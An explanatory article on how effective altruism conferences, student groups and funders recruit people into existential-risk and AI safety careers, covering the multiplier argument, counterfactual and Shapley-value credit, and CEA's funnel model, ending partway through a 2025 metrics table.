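# Effective altruism conferences and university groups as recruitment for existential-risk careers

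## Effective altruism, existential risk and the search for people

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or time, and then act on the answer. It began in Oxford in the late 2000s, among philosophers who wanted to give more to charities that fight poverty and to choose those charities better. From the 2010s on, its organisations added conferences, student groups, reading courses and grants. These brought in new people, most of them young, and encouraged them to plan their careers around doing the most good. For many, that has meant working on existential risk, above all the risk from advanced AI.

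The movement is small for the attention it gets. In a 2024 survey cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), members' average age was 32.4, nearly 69% were male and 75% were white. Many members have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2026 several senior Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name, and by November eNCA was reporting accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

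### From donating to choosing a career

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. According to Giving What We Can, 64 people joined within a year and pledged a total of $21 million. Volunteers ran the organization until the summer of 2012. Its approach was unusual because it compared charities. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical account from 2022, gives the standard example of a mosquito net, which costs very little relative to its chance of saving a life. A donor who reasons this way will pay for nets in sub-Saharan Africa rather than give to the local food bank.

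Income limits what a person can give, so the founders soon turned to jobs. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation named after the rough number of hours in a working life. One of the movement's early suggestions was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job, in finance or software for example, and donating much of the salary. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started the same year as an umbrella for the two projects. According to the Centre's *About CEA*, the term "effective altruism" came out of that process.

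A career is a much bigger commitment than a pledge. Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that someone who is 30% altruistic can donate 30% of their income but can rarely give a cause 30% of their working week, because "either you work in the cause or you don't."

### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom explained that a world war with conventional weapons falls outside it, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is broader and covers severe harm on a worldwide scale. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, an account of its grants, the funder Coefficient Giving uses the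 example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill coined the word in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*. Not everyone in effective altruism holds the view, and global health and farm animals remain important "cause areas", the movement's term for the problems its members choose to work on.

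The link between longtermism and existential risk is partly arithmetic. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. At least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could then lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom acknowledged that this assumes the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whether the person exists now or will exist in the distant future.

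Some people reject those assumptions and still take the risks seriously. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the total existential risk this century typically put it at 10–20%, but he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. If they are anywhere near right, the danger to people alive today would justify a good deal of work.

It is also hard to know whether any given piece of work lowers the risk at all, because nobody can count averted catastrophes the way a charity counts the nets it hands out. MIT Technology Review therefore found accountability much harder for causes such as AI safety. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told the magazine that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence when people are starving.

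### Why people seemed scarcer than money

By 2015 Todd thought that the movement was too attached to donating. Its first members had started by asking how to spend money well, so they had looked for and found causes that were short of money. He proposed that a cause lacks a certain kind of worker if adding one, on a salary, would produce much more progress than adding the same sum in funding. He thought AI safety met this test. Research centres had just raised large grants and might not be able to fill their posts, and Elon Musk had put $10 million into the field. Todd argued that higher salaries would not help much, since the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. Donors would also struggle to supervise the work, because it is hard to tell from day to day whether such research is making progress, and he inferred that only people who cared deeply about the subject were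 worth hiring. On this reasoning, the field was short of researchers who shared the movement's concerns, so recruiters had to persuade people as well as find them.

Much of the evidence came from conversations with leaders and funders in the field, and the organisation presenting it gives careers advice and expected to play a large part in the solution. Todd also reported that groups campaigning against factory farming were an exception, with plenty of keen volunteers but no money to hire them. He conceded that the effect of adding a talented person is much harder to measure than the effect of extra funding, which a donor can test by paying for more of something and measuring the result, ideally in a randomised trial.

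80,000 Hours later narrowed the claim in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, arguing that a field usually lacks particular skills rather than "talent" in general. Its first example in AI was machine-learning researchers, especially those capable of field-defining work. This claim is harder for a student group to act on, because a bright second-year undergraduate cannot fill such a gap, at least not for years.

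The money meanwhile grew faster than the membership. In July 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd put the funds committed to the movement at about $46 billion and its active members at about 7,400. He illustrated the imbalance with what he called "semi-made-up numbers":

- In 2015 there is $10 billion and there are 2,500 people. Employing 30% of them at $100,000 each costs $75 million a year. The capital can yield $200 million a year indefinitely, which leaves $125 million over.
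- In 2021 there is $50 billion and there are 7,500 people. Employing 30% of them costs $225 million. The capital yields $1 billion, which leaves $775 million.

Donors can invest the surplus or use it to pay people outside the movement, but Todd worried that some of the best projects need people who share the movement's outlook. He described his estimates as extremely rough and warned that one large holding, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, could easily lose 80% of its value. FTX collapsed sixteen months later. If people are the scarce resource, someone who brings in several others may achieve more than someone who does the work alone, and this became the main argument for recruiting.

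### Organisations and programmes

CEA runs or supports most of the programmes that recruit under the movement's name. Its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar (2026), report in *Building sustainable momentum* that it had 66 core staff at the end of 2025 and operational costs of $21.8 million for the year. 80,000 Hours publishes research on careers and advises people choosing one; in 2021 about 150,000 people subscribed to its newsletter.

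The largest funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, for causes ranging from malaria to housing.

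One of Open Philanthropy's teams works to increase the number of people who try to prevent catastrophes. Funders call this capacity building. It overlaps a great deal with what the movement usually calls community building, which means bringing people into effective altruism or keeping them in it. The team used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reports that the team has made more than 1,270 grants, totaling over $440 million.

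The programmes themselves have names that can mislead a newcomer:

- EA Global: conferences that CEA organises itself, for people who already know the core ideas and are acting on them. Everyone has to apply.
- EAGx: conferences that local organisers put on with CEA's money and support, for a wider and more regional audience.
- University group: a student society for effective altruism. The people who run it, often students themselves, are its organisers.
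- City group: a similar group for people who live in one place, whether or not they study there.
- Introductory fellowship: a free reading and discussion course on effective altruism, typically eight weeks long. It is neither a job nor a stipend.
- Community-building grant: money that supports a person or group in organising locally, in some cases as a full-time job.

### Counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Take a computer science student who joins a free reading course, enjoys it, and two years later starts a job in AI safety. The organiser might count that as one career. Suppose, though, that the student had already read the main books, was in touch with a researcher in the field, and would have applied for the same job anyway. Then the course had a counterfactual effect of about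 zero, however good the discussions were. If it made the student apply a year sooner, the effect is one extra year of work. And perhaps the employer would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as able, in which case even that year is worth less than it looks. (80,000 Hours calls this problem "replaceability".)

No one can observe the same student both with and without the course, so any estimate of its effect has to come from a comparison with similar people or from the student's own guess.

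Donations are easier to estimate, though the calculation still takes several steps. Zach and Oscar report 151 pledges of 10% and 205 trial pledges at the movement's conferences in 2025. Giving What We Can counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, which makes the total equivalent to 171.5 full pledges. It estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 of effective lifetime giving that would not otherwise have happened, or about $2.6 million in total. CEA had not yet tried to work out how much of this the conferences caused.

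The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was at an even earlier stage in measuring its effect on careers. At the start of 2026, a reader of its *CEA is growing again* asked whether CEA had considered assessing its impact through changed careers and increased funding. A staff member who had joined the month before to build up CEA's evaluation work replied that this was a top priority but that the learning had only just begun.

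### Timeline

- 2009: Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can.
- 2011: 80,000 Hours and CEA start up.
- 2013: The first Effective Altruism Summit takes place. (The EA Summits of today are one-day introductory events and a separate series.)
- 2015–2016: CEA begins the EA Global series, then helps local organisers hold the first EAGx conferences.
- 2018–2020: CEA awards its first Community Building Grants in 2018. By 2020 it is funding full-time organisers in 20 places.
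- 2022: The boom year. The Centre for Effective Altruism puts 208 organisers through its mentoring programme for university groups, a tenfold increase, and counts about five times as many new connections at its events as the year before.
- November 2022: FTX collapses. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent backers.
- 2023–2024: Engagement with most of CEA's programmes falls moderately in both years.
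- 2025: Engagement grows by 20–25%, against a target of 7.5–10%. In November Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.

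## The multiplier argument for recruiting others

The multiplier argument is that recruiting often does more to reduce existential risk than direct work, such as research or policy advice, because a single recruit may do decades of direct work. The size of this advantage depends on several quantities that nobody has measured well, and on whether the recruits' work does good.

### The friend who joins for life

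*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives a simple version of the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds much of this recruiting. Suppose a researcher can spend a little time either on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles the researcher's lifetime effect, because it adds the friend's career to the researcher's own. If this takes one year of a forty-year career, the two of them do 39 + 40 = 79 years of direct work instead of 40.

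Bergal points out that the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Most of the post is about persuasion. To answer the objection that people choose careers too haphazardly for anyone to steer them, Bergal cites surveys in which people in the field named what had influenced them, and nine testimonials that Bergal chose and describes as partly cherry-picked. These sources are good evidence that programmes sometimes change careers, but much weaker evidence of how often, since they mostly leave out people who went through the same programmes and then took other jobs.

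Bergal has no rigorous method for valuing direct work, but offers a bold intuition that many of the latest hires at places like Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could start or help start capacity-building organisations, and would do more good there. Bergal put this to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. He didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. He also thought that MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, looked at least competitive with Redwood as a way of getting research done.

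Most of the people who make this case run or fund such programmes, so they know them best but also have the most reason to think well of them. *AI safety undervalues founders*, which also makes the case, opens with its author declaring a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder.

### The argument as a formula

In Bergal's example the friend is certain to join, would not have joined otherwise, never leaves, and is exactly as good as the recruiter. An organiser working with a roomful of students loses something at each of these points:

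careers gained = people reached × share who switch × share of those who would not have switched anyway × share who stay × quality relative to the recruiter

Take an organiser who spends one year on 40 students, and let a career last 40 years. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Hopeful case | Gloomy case |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 40 | 40 |
| Share who switch | 5% | 2.5% |
| Share who would not have switched anyway | 50% | 20% |
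| Share who stay | 60% | 30% |
| Quality relative to the recruiter | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Careers gained | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Career-years gained | 19.2 | 1.2 |

In the hopeful case, the organiser gives up one year of direct work and gets 19.2 years in return. In the gloomy case, the return is only 1.2 years. No single entry differs between the columns by more than a factor of 2.5, but the differences multiply, making the result sixteen times smaller. An organiser who is slightly too optimistic about each number can easily mistake the gloomy case for the hopeful one.

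80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* includes a similar calculation for a real organisation, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot's team of seven has added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and a low figure is plausible because people who sign up for a course on AI safety are often interested in the subject already. At 1%, the total would be about ten careers, for seven staff plus the facilitators who teach the courses. That might still beat direct work, but a high dropout rate could erase the advantage.

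### People whom the recruiting puts off

So far the formula only adds. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a bad introduction can discourage people, and that the most capable may be the easiest to lose, because they have high standards and good alternatives. Suppose that for every 100 students the organiser reaches, one who would have entered the field anyway decides against it, and that this student would have been as good as the organiser. With the staying rates from the table, the losses are:

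- Hopeful case: 40 × 1% × 60% = 0.24 careers, or 9.6 career-years. Half the gain is gone.
- Gloomy case: 40 × 1% × 30% = 0.12 careers, or 4.8 career-years. This is four times the gain, and the organiser has done net harm.

In the pessimistic case, losing one student in 400 is enough to cancel the entire benefit of recruiting. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who don't get involved are hard to survey.

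The damage can also spread beyond the people in the room. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, modelled this with two quantities for each person. Awareness is how much the person knows about a movement. Inclination is how favourably the person regards it, or would on learning more. Publicity raises awareness among many people, while advocacy reaches fewer and improves their inclination. Which of them a movement needs depends on where it is heading. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, distinguished four possible futures:

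- Saturation: the movement has all the people its work requires.
- Acceptance: nearly everyone comes to agree with it.
- Collapse: opinion turns against it, or its supporters lose interest, and it shrinks.
- Controversy: nearly everyone knows about it, and only a fraction support it.

Under saturation or acceptance, the movement reaches the same final size whatever recruiters do, so recruiting only gets it there sooner. The benefit is the eventual size minus the current size, multiplied by the time gained. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a movement of 10,000 people that grows by 10 a day towards 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring the whole curve forward by one day, which adds the work of 90,000 people for a day, or about 250 years of work. Each recruit is therefore worth about 25 years. A recruit is worth only 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 people, but 2,500 years if it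 will reach 10 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on the movement's eventual size, which nobody can forecast with confidence.

The calculation changes when recruitment is controversial, because recruiters can then affect the movement's final size. Cotton-Barratt imagined the same movement heading for one million people, and a stunt that brings in 300 recruits but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. Today 1% is only 100 people, so the stunt produces a net gain at first. It also speeds up growth by a month, which is worth roughly 990,000 people × 1/12 of a year, or 82,500 years of work. But at full size the movement has 10,000 fewer people, and over twenty years it loses 200,000 years of work, more than twice the gain. A student group that presses newcomers hard faces the same trade-off. It may win a few more recruits this year but have a bad name on campus for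 much longer.

He also gave dollar estimates, which he said were "basically pulled out of my head". He valued getting one person into the movement at about $300,000 worth of direct work, and noticeably improving one person's opinion of it at about $150,000. If worsening an opinion does as much harm as improving one does good, a recruiter who wins one person and leaves three others with a noticeably worse view has done net harm. These estimates depend on a guess that effective altruism could grow very large, with a middle estimate of a million people. He assumed growth of 10 people a day, but Todd's figure of 7,400 active members in 2021 implies closer to two. A smaller final size therefore now looks more likely, which reduces the expected harm from a lasting bad reputation.

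Two of Cotton-Barratt's caveats matter for existential risk. In a 2017 foreword he wrote that large movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling the membership might do much less than double the value. For some problems the ideal community might be quite small, made up of the people best placed to contribute. In 2015 he also thought that a shortage of credible direct work was holding back attention to existential risk, which made doing such work one of the best ways to attract people. That shortage has presumably eased, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time on AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025.

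### The meta trap

Anyone who accepts the multiplier argument can apply it again. If recruiting a researcher beats doing research, then recruiting a recruiter may beat recruiting a researcher, and so on. Effective altruists call work on growing the movement "meta", and some critics within the movement called the danger in this reasoning the "meta trap".

A donor might pay someone to find mentors, who advise new student groups, which bring in students, who take jobs, which reduce some risk. If each of these five links has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain holds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The plan may still be a good one, because the payoff may be large and a mentoring scheme that supports fifty groups can survive the failure of many of them. Supporting many groups does less to offset errors of judgement. People who found such organisations tend to believe in them already,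 so they probably overestimate their impact more often than they underestimate it. If each of four organisations in a chain overrates its own contribution by 50%, the one at the top overrates the final result about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

Long chains also make people rely on substitutes for the real aim, which is years away. A funder who judges groups by size gives organisers a reason to list everyone who came for the free food. An organiser who counts pledges may pressure students to sign pledges that they stop honouring after graduation. Averages also mislead, because an organisation that has done very well per dollar has usually paid for its best activities first, so the next dollar will buy something less effective.

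At the extreme is a club whose only activity is recruiting for the club. Student groups do send people into jobs elsewhere, so the complete version seems unlikely. A milder one is possible, in which the ablest students spend their best years organising and the causes get whoever is left. Recent figures for AI safety suggest the opposite problem, if anything. 80,000 Hours reports that most participants in the Pathfinder Fellowship, a scheme that trains people to run AI safety groups at universities, have gone into research instead. It also cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in AI safety in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. (The estimate comes from two organisations that themselves recruit and train people.)

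People can also split their time between recruiting and direct work. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Bergal that researchers should spend a larger share of their time on capacity building. When researchers recruit, there are fewer steps between recruiting and direct work, and newcomers meet someone who does the job.

### Several organisations and one career

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In a testimonial for Bergal, he said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credited personal grants that removed his worries about money, several people in the San Francisco area who encouraged him, and the donors who supplied Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all of these, it would be accurate to credit each one with Apollo's entire existence.

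*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* sets out the general case. Four organisations work on a project with benefit x, which would be lost if any one of them withdrew. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of x, although together they produce only x. These figures are consistent, but funders who add them up can spend more than the benefit is worth. Suppose a student's change of career is worth $2,000 and five organisations each spend $1,000 to bring it about. Each reports a return of two to one, but together they have spent $5,000 to gain $2,000.

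Counterfactual effects can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and since either would have done so without the other, each had a counterfactual effect of zero. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued for a different way of sharing credit, taken from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the participants joining a project one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. Do this for every possible order of arrival and take the average, which is the participant's Shapley value. In symbols, with n participants and v(S) for what a set S of them would achieve alone, participant i receives

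Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley values always add up to the total value produced, so Newton and Leibniz get half the credit each. The five organisations get $400 each, less than the $1,000 each spent, which shows the waste. Nuño Sempere also considered an organisation with a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. No single applicant has any counterfactual effect, because another would fill the post. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 units, and each applicant's is 8.33. On this account, a recruiter who supplies one more applicant for a scarce job deserves very little credit. AI safety may not work this way, because 80,000 Hours says that the gap between an employer's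 best and second-best candidate is often large and that some posts attract nobody suitable.

Counterfactual impact can still be a better guide than the Shapley value for a single decision. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund one project worth 15 units or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. If each maximises counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project because each counts all 15 units, and together they produce 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value corrects this by crediting each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project. But suppose one donor has already paid half the cost of the joint project. The other can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding a separate project, yet a simple Shapley calculation still gives the separate project a higher value. An organiser deciding whether to run a course can reasonably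 take next month's conference as given, but a funder adding up the returns on all its grants cannot.

The bigger difficulty is that a Shapley value requires data on what various hypothetical coalitions would have achieved, as Côté and Steuwer (2022) observe in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They were writing about charities that fight harmful social norms, but careers raise the same problem. Five organisations can be combined in 32 ways, from none of them to all five. To share the credit for one student, an evaluator must know whether that student would have changed career under each combination, but has seen only one. The result also depends on who counts as a participant. In an example of Sempere's about vaccination in India, a charity's share drops from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he counts the government as ten agencies instead of one.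 It is similarly unclear who counts as a participant in a career change, since the student took part too, and perhaps so did a roommate and the writer of a persuasive book.

### Short timelines

The formula's forty-year career looks optimistic to people who expect AI to overtake human researchers soon. Bergal's post drew this objection on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. One commenter expected AI to surpass top experts in 2028 and guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would already put less effort into people at the earliest stages.

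Bergal, who posts there as abergal, agreed that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students, but had often seen other recruits, including some university students, start useful work less than a year after first getting involved. If human work on the problem matters for only five more years, the hopeful case yields 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 career-years when recruits are useful from the start. It yields 1.92 when they need a year of preparation and 0.96 when they need three, which is slightly less than the organiser gave up. The gloomy case never yields more than 0.15. On such timelines, recruiting a second-year undergraduate is hard to justify unless that person can contribute almost immediately.

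Another commenter replied that research was the wrong measure, since most of the good comes from helping people understand the situation and what might reduce the danger. A third expected much more money for AI safety soon, especially from donors at Anthropic, which would make capable people scarcer relative to funding. Both points have some merit, but they are better reasons to recruit writers, policy staff and founders than to recruit more junior researchers.

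### Whether the recruits do good

Recruiting can also multiply harm. Some people who enter AI safety later work on making AI more capable, and several commenters on Bergal's post worried that this brings the danger closer. A defender of MATS replied with a hypothetical example: if there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 more people to each side, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. This defense only works if the ratio is what matters. If the world mainly needs more time, adding 500 capabilities researchers makes things worse.

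A commenter from MATS said the programme has eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. At that ratio, and assuming equal ability, MATS does net harm only if one capabilities researcher undoes the work of more than eight safety researchers. The commenter thought that one safety researcher probably offsets about a hundred capabilities researchers. A sceptic objected to dividing researchers this way because some alignment research also speeds up AI development, whatever the job title.

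One commenter objected more broadly that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people working on existential risk, so anyone who counts them should probably conclude that capacity building has done strong net harm to date. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the labs as a harm must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks as a benefit. Without that movement, Bergal thinks, the world would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. So much other money and talent now flows into AI that any further acceleration from recruiting should be small.

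Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same point about accounting but found it quite plausible that the total is negative. He thinks some capacity building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. Bergal also recommends judging programmes one by one, and says they can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to a broad audience, alienating likely sympathisers, and empowering people who make things worse, with Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of the damage. Bergal's best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, but the post gives little support for it and invites doubters to talk in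 person.

The formula also leaves out the value of what recruits would otherwise have done. One commenter asked Bergal why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety, and reported meeting dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. One person replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communicators, and that capable people often stay away because they underrate themselves. Another said they knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk, and called the situation an emergency for which many people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing. Neither person estimated the value of the work left behind. If a doctor's old job did half as much good per year as the new one, the gain from recruiting that doctor is half what the formula implies.

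## The funnel model, from Harvard's 2018 plan to the counts of 2025

Whether recruiting beats direct work depends on how many of the people an organiser reaches later change careers. CEA has long pictured this as a funnel, in which many people hear of effective altruism, fewer take part and a few devote their careers to it. A student organiser at Harvard planned a year's activities around the funnel in 2018, and CEA still uses a version of it to set its targets.

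### Circles, stages and leakage

CEA published the funnel in the spring of 2018 as one of several models, and told its mailing list that each model captures one side of the community and hides other important issues (CEA, 2018). *The Concentric Circles model* sorts people by engagement, meaning how well they know the ideas, how much they devote to acting on them and how much time they spend with the community. *The Funnel Model* treats the outer circles as the top of a sales funnel and lists the programmes that help people move into the next circle.

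| Circle | Who is in it | Programmes leading to the next circle |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Might like effective altruism but have not engaged with it | Newsletter, local groups |
| Followers | Have spent a couple of hours on it and find it plausible, but do not act | Local groups, Giving What We Can, EAGx, online content |
| Participants | Have spent a couple of days on it and want to act | EA Global, CEA internships |
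| Contributors | Have spent weeks or months on it and will make significant sacrifices | Grants, outreach events, coaching |
| Core | Have given it their careers and most of their resources | None directly, though CEA runs some events for leaders |
| Leadership | Lead major organisations or the movement's thinking | |

The circles represent engagement, not impact. CEA gives the example of Bill Gates, who has probably had more impact than nearly everyone in the movement but is far from its core.

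At the time, CEA was concentrating on the step from contributor to core. It thought that many contributors were willing and able to work full-time on major problems, and needed skills and contacts. CEA's *A Model of an EA Group* gives similar advice to local groups, especially student ones. It calls people dropping out before the end "leakage". According to the guide, organisers should try to avoid leakage but will cause some whenever they set priorities, because time spent persuading newcomers leaves less for committed members' career plans. The guide favours getting a few people all the way through over moving everybody on one stage.

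An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose 200 students come to a first event, 40 take a course, 10 stay on and 2 change career. Doubling the share who pass any one stage gives 4 careers instead of 2, whichever stage it is. At the last stage, though, the organiser only has to work with 10 people. (A new group has nobody near the end yet, so the guide suggests that it may do better to start at the top.)

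The guide proposes judging a group by how many members are in, or intend to take, high-impact careers on "priority paths". It warns that targeting any such measure can make it misleading, as when a group gives out many books to people who don't want them. It also concedes that moving the most promising people through the funnel conflicts with building an inclusive community, which it calls a large limitation and leaves for others to solve.

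### The plan for Harvard

In *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, Cullen O'Keefe planned a year's work for a student group that covered every Harvard school except the undergraduate college. O'Keefe judged each activity by how it would move people further down the funnel. O'Keefe thought most of the group's value would come from "Core EAs", people who give effective altruism at least 80% of the weight when they choose a career path, and that the group should therefore get students to consider such a career when they otherwise would not have, deepen their commitment, and protect them from burnout and drift.

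Like Todd, O'Keefe thought that people were scarcer than money. In a survey by 80,000 Hours, the movement's organisations rated their shortage of funds at 1.3 out of 4 on average, and said they would want $250,000 to give up their latest junior hire for three years. O'Keefe inferred that the group's resources would almost always do the most good when aimed at careers. This probably goes too far, because the $250,000 is what employers would want for someone they had already hired, and most students who come to a group's events will never be hired by these organisations.

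The plan also adopted CEA's view that some people may have many orders of magnitude more impact than average because of their money, skills or contacts. Harvard's comparative advantage was access to young, promising and well-connected students. These students could not yet do much for the movement, but they were unusually free to choose a career, and the university's name would give them political and social capital.

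Several changes to the group's activities followed:

- Outreach: give newcomers a taste of effective altruism instead of a full introduction, which tends to be shallow and overwhelming. Talks and student fairs could stay, with more about concrete projects and less about concepts such as longtermism, although the group itself was to follow CEA's longtermist approach.
- One-on-ones: meet interested people privately to make friends, explain ideas with more nuance and point them to reading. Agreeing to meet was also a light test of reliability. O'Keefe quoted a rule of thumb from organisers at Harvard and Oxford, that a seven-hour project should be worth at least seven one-on-ones.
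- Socials: hold regular, somewhat structured events, since people who feel at home in the movement and identify with it are more likely to stay.
- Pledges: spend less time persuading students to pledge donations.

O'Keefe kept some pledge work, partly because it brings people into effective altruism. O'Keefe had come to it through an interest in pledges to fight global poverty.

Holly Elmore, who commented on a draft, worried that the plan seemed to turn effective altruism into "a secret society". Elmore guessed that spreading the ideas widely at Harvard would raise their prestige, lead people to give more, and turn up potential core members. In Elmore's experience, the Harvard groups had been strongest when they did a lot in public and also worked hard on their core organisers behind the scenes. O'Keefe largely agreed that public work was valuable, but thought developing Core EAs was more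 valuable. Elmore also asked whether the group was just a feeder for the movement's organisations. O'Keefe replied that a Core EA need not follow the career paths 80,000 Hours favoured, and that organisers who knew a student well could give less orthodox advice.

The document is a plan and contains no results. O'Keefe admitted to having no solid model of how people move from interest to full commitment.

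Harvard's undergraduates had their own group, which was structured much like a funnel by the time Scott and Wall-Feng described it in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (Harvard Crimson, 2023). Its president, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed that 20 to 50 students took part regularly, with dozens more in introductory fellowships and hundreds on the mailing lists. About 40 students had taken the seven-week Arete Fellowship the previous autumn. One of its chairs, Daniela Shuman, said the group focused mainly on getting "high-potential individuals" into careers where they could work on the problems it cared about.

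The later stages had fewer people and a narrower range of subjects. The fellowship's five main topics included global health and animal welfare, but Zazie Huml, who later joined the board, remembered the group as "only focused on longtermism and AI". Huml nearly left, but a member said that anyone who took the initiative would get support, and Huml went on to lead several global health projects, including a study of lead exposure. Jurkovic told the Crimson that the group tried not to favour any problem unfairly, but guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on anything else. Some of them also belonged to a separate AI safety group.

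The group may have affected what students planned to do. Jōsh Mysoré loved poetry but intended to study computer science and linguistics, believing that poetry would not do people enough good. Another student knew a member who disliked computer science but stuck with it as the most effective use of their time. Neither example shows that the group caused the choice, and the second suggests a downside that a count of career changes would not include.

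In 2022 part of an Open Philanthropy grant paid for a weekend retreat at a venue that charged about $5,000 a night. Trevor Levin, co-president of the university-wide group, compared the cost with what companies spend on recruitment and guessed that several people had joined because of a retreat. The organisers seem to have had some doubts, since their feedback form asked how uncomfortable the spending had made people feel.

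### People who do not fit the funnel

Vaidehi Agarwalla and Arjun Khandelwal object that the model assumes a straight path inwards and defines people by what they contribute to the movement. They drew on about 22 interviews, held in 2019, with people who were considering or going through a career change. Many of their routes were hard to fit into any set of stages:

- "Carla" did technical AI research, found that it suited her badly and felt guilty about leaving a path for which she seemed perfect. She later turned to mental health and therapy work.
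- "Daniel" hardly engaged with the community at all. He read 80,000 Hours, did his own research and trained as a nurse practitioner, planning to donate half his income.
- "Edward" knew of the movement for years, spent some of them "on autopilot", and became seriously involved only in 2018. He then wanted to work on AI alignment, but a chronic injury held him up.

By CEA's definitions, Daniel is barely engaged with the community, but his career and donations put him near the centre. Agarwalla and Khandelwal say the funnel leaves out people like him, who use the ideas but rarely take part. It also leaves out active members who may never reach the core, and people who leave. An organiser who follows only those who stay will not learn why the others left or whether they had a grievance.

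The interviews show that winding paths exist, but not how common they are, because there were few interviewees and all of them were considering or making a change. Agarwalla and Khandelwal accept that the funnel suits an employer filling a post, or a group that wants its members to become more active. Their alternative follows each person's relationship with effective altruism over time. They acknowledge that it is more complicated and gives an organiser little help in deciding whom to prioritise, which a student with ten free hours a week still has to do.

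### CEA's counts for 2025

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) returned to the funnel when engagement with its programmes was falling. In *Growing requires growth*, Jessica McCurdy recalls being overwhelmed by the number of possible measures, all far from perfect, before the team settled on a funnel with six tiers. CEA set targets for the four middle tiers in 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

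| Tier | What puts a person in it | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Exploring | For example, viewing three pages of the main website, clicking a link in the newsletter or logging in to the forum | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
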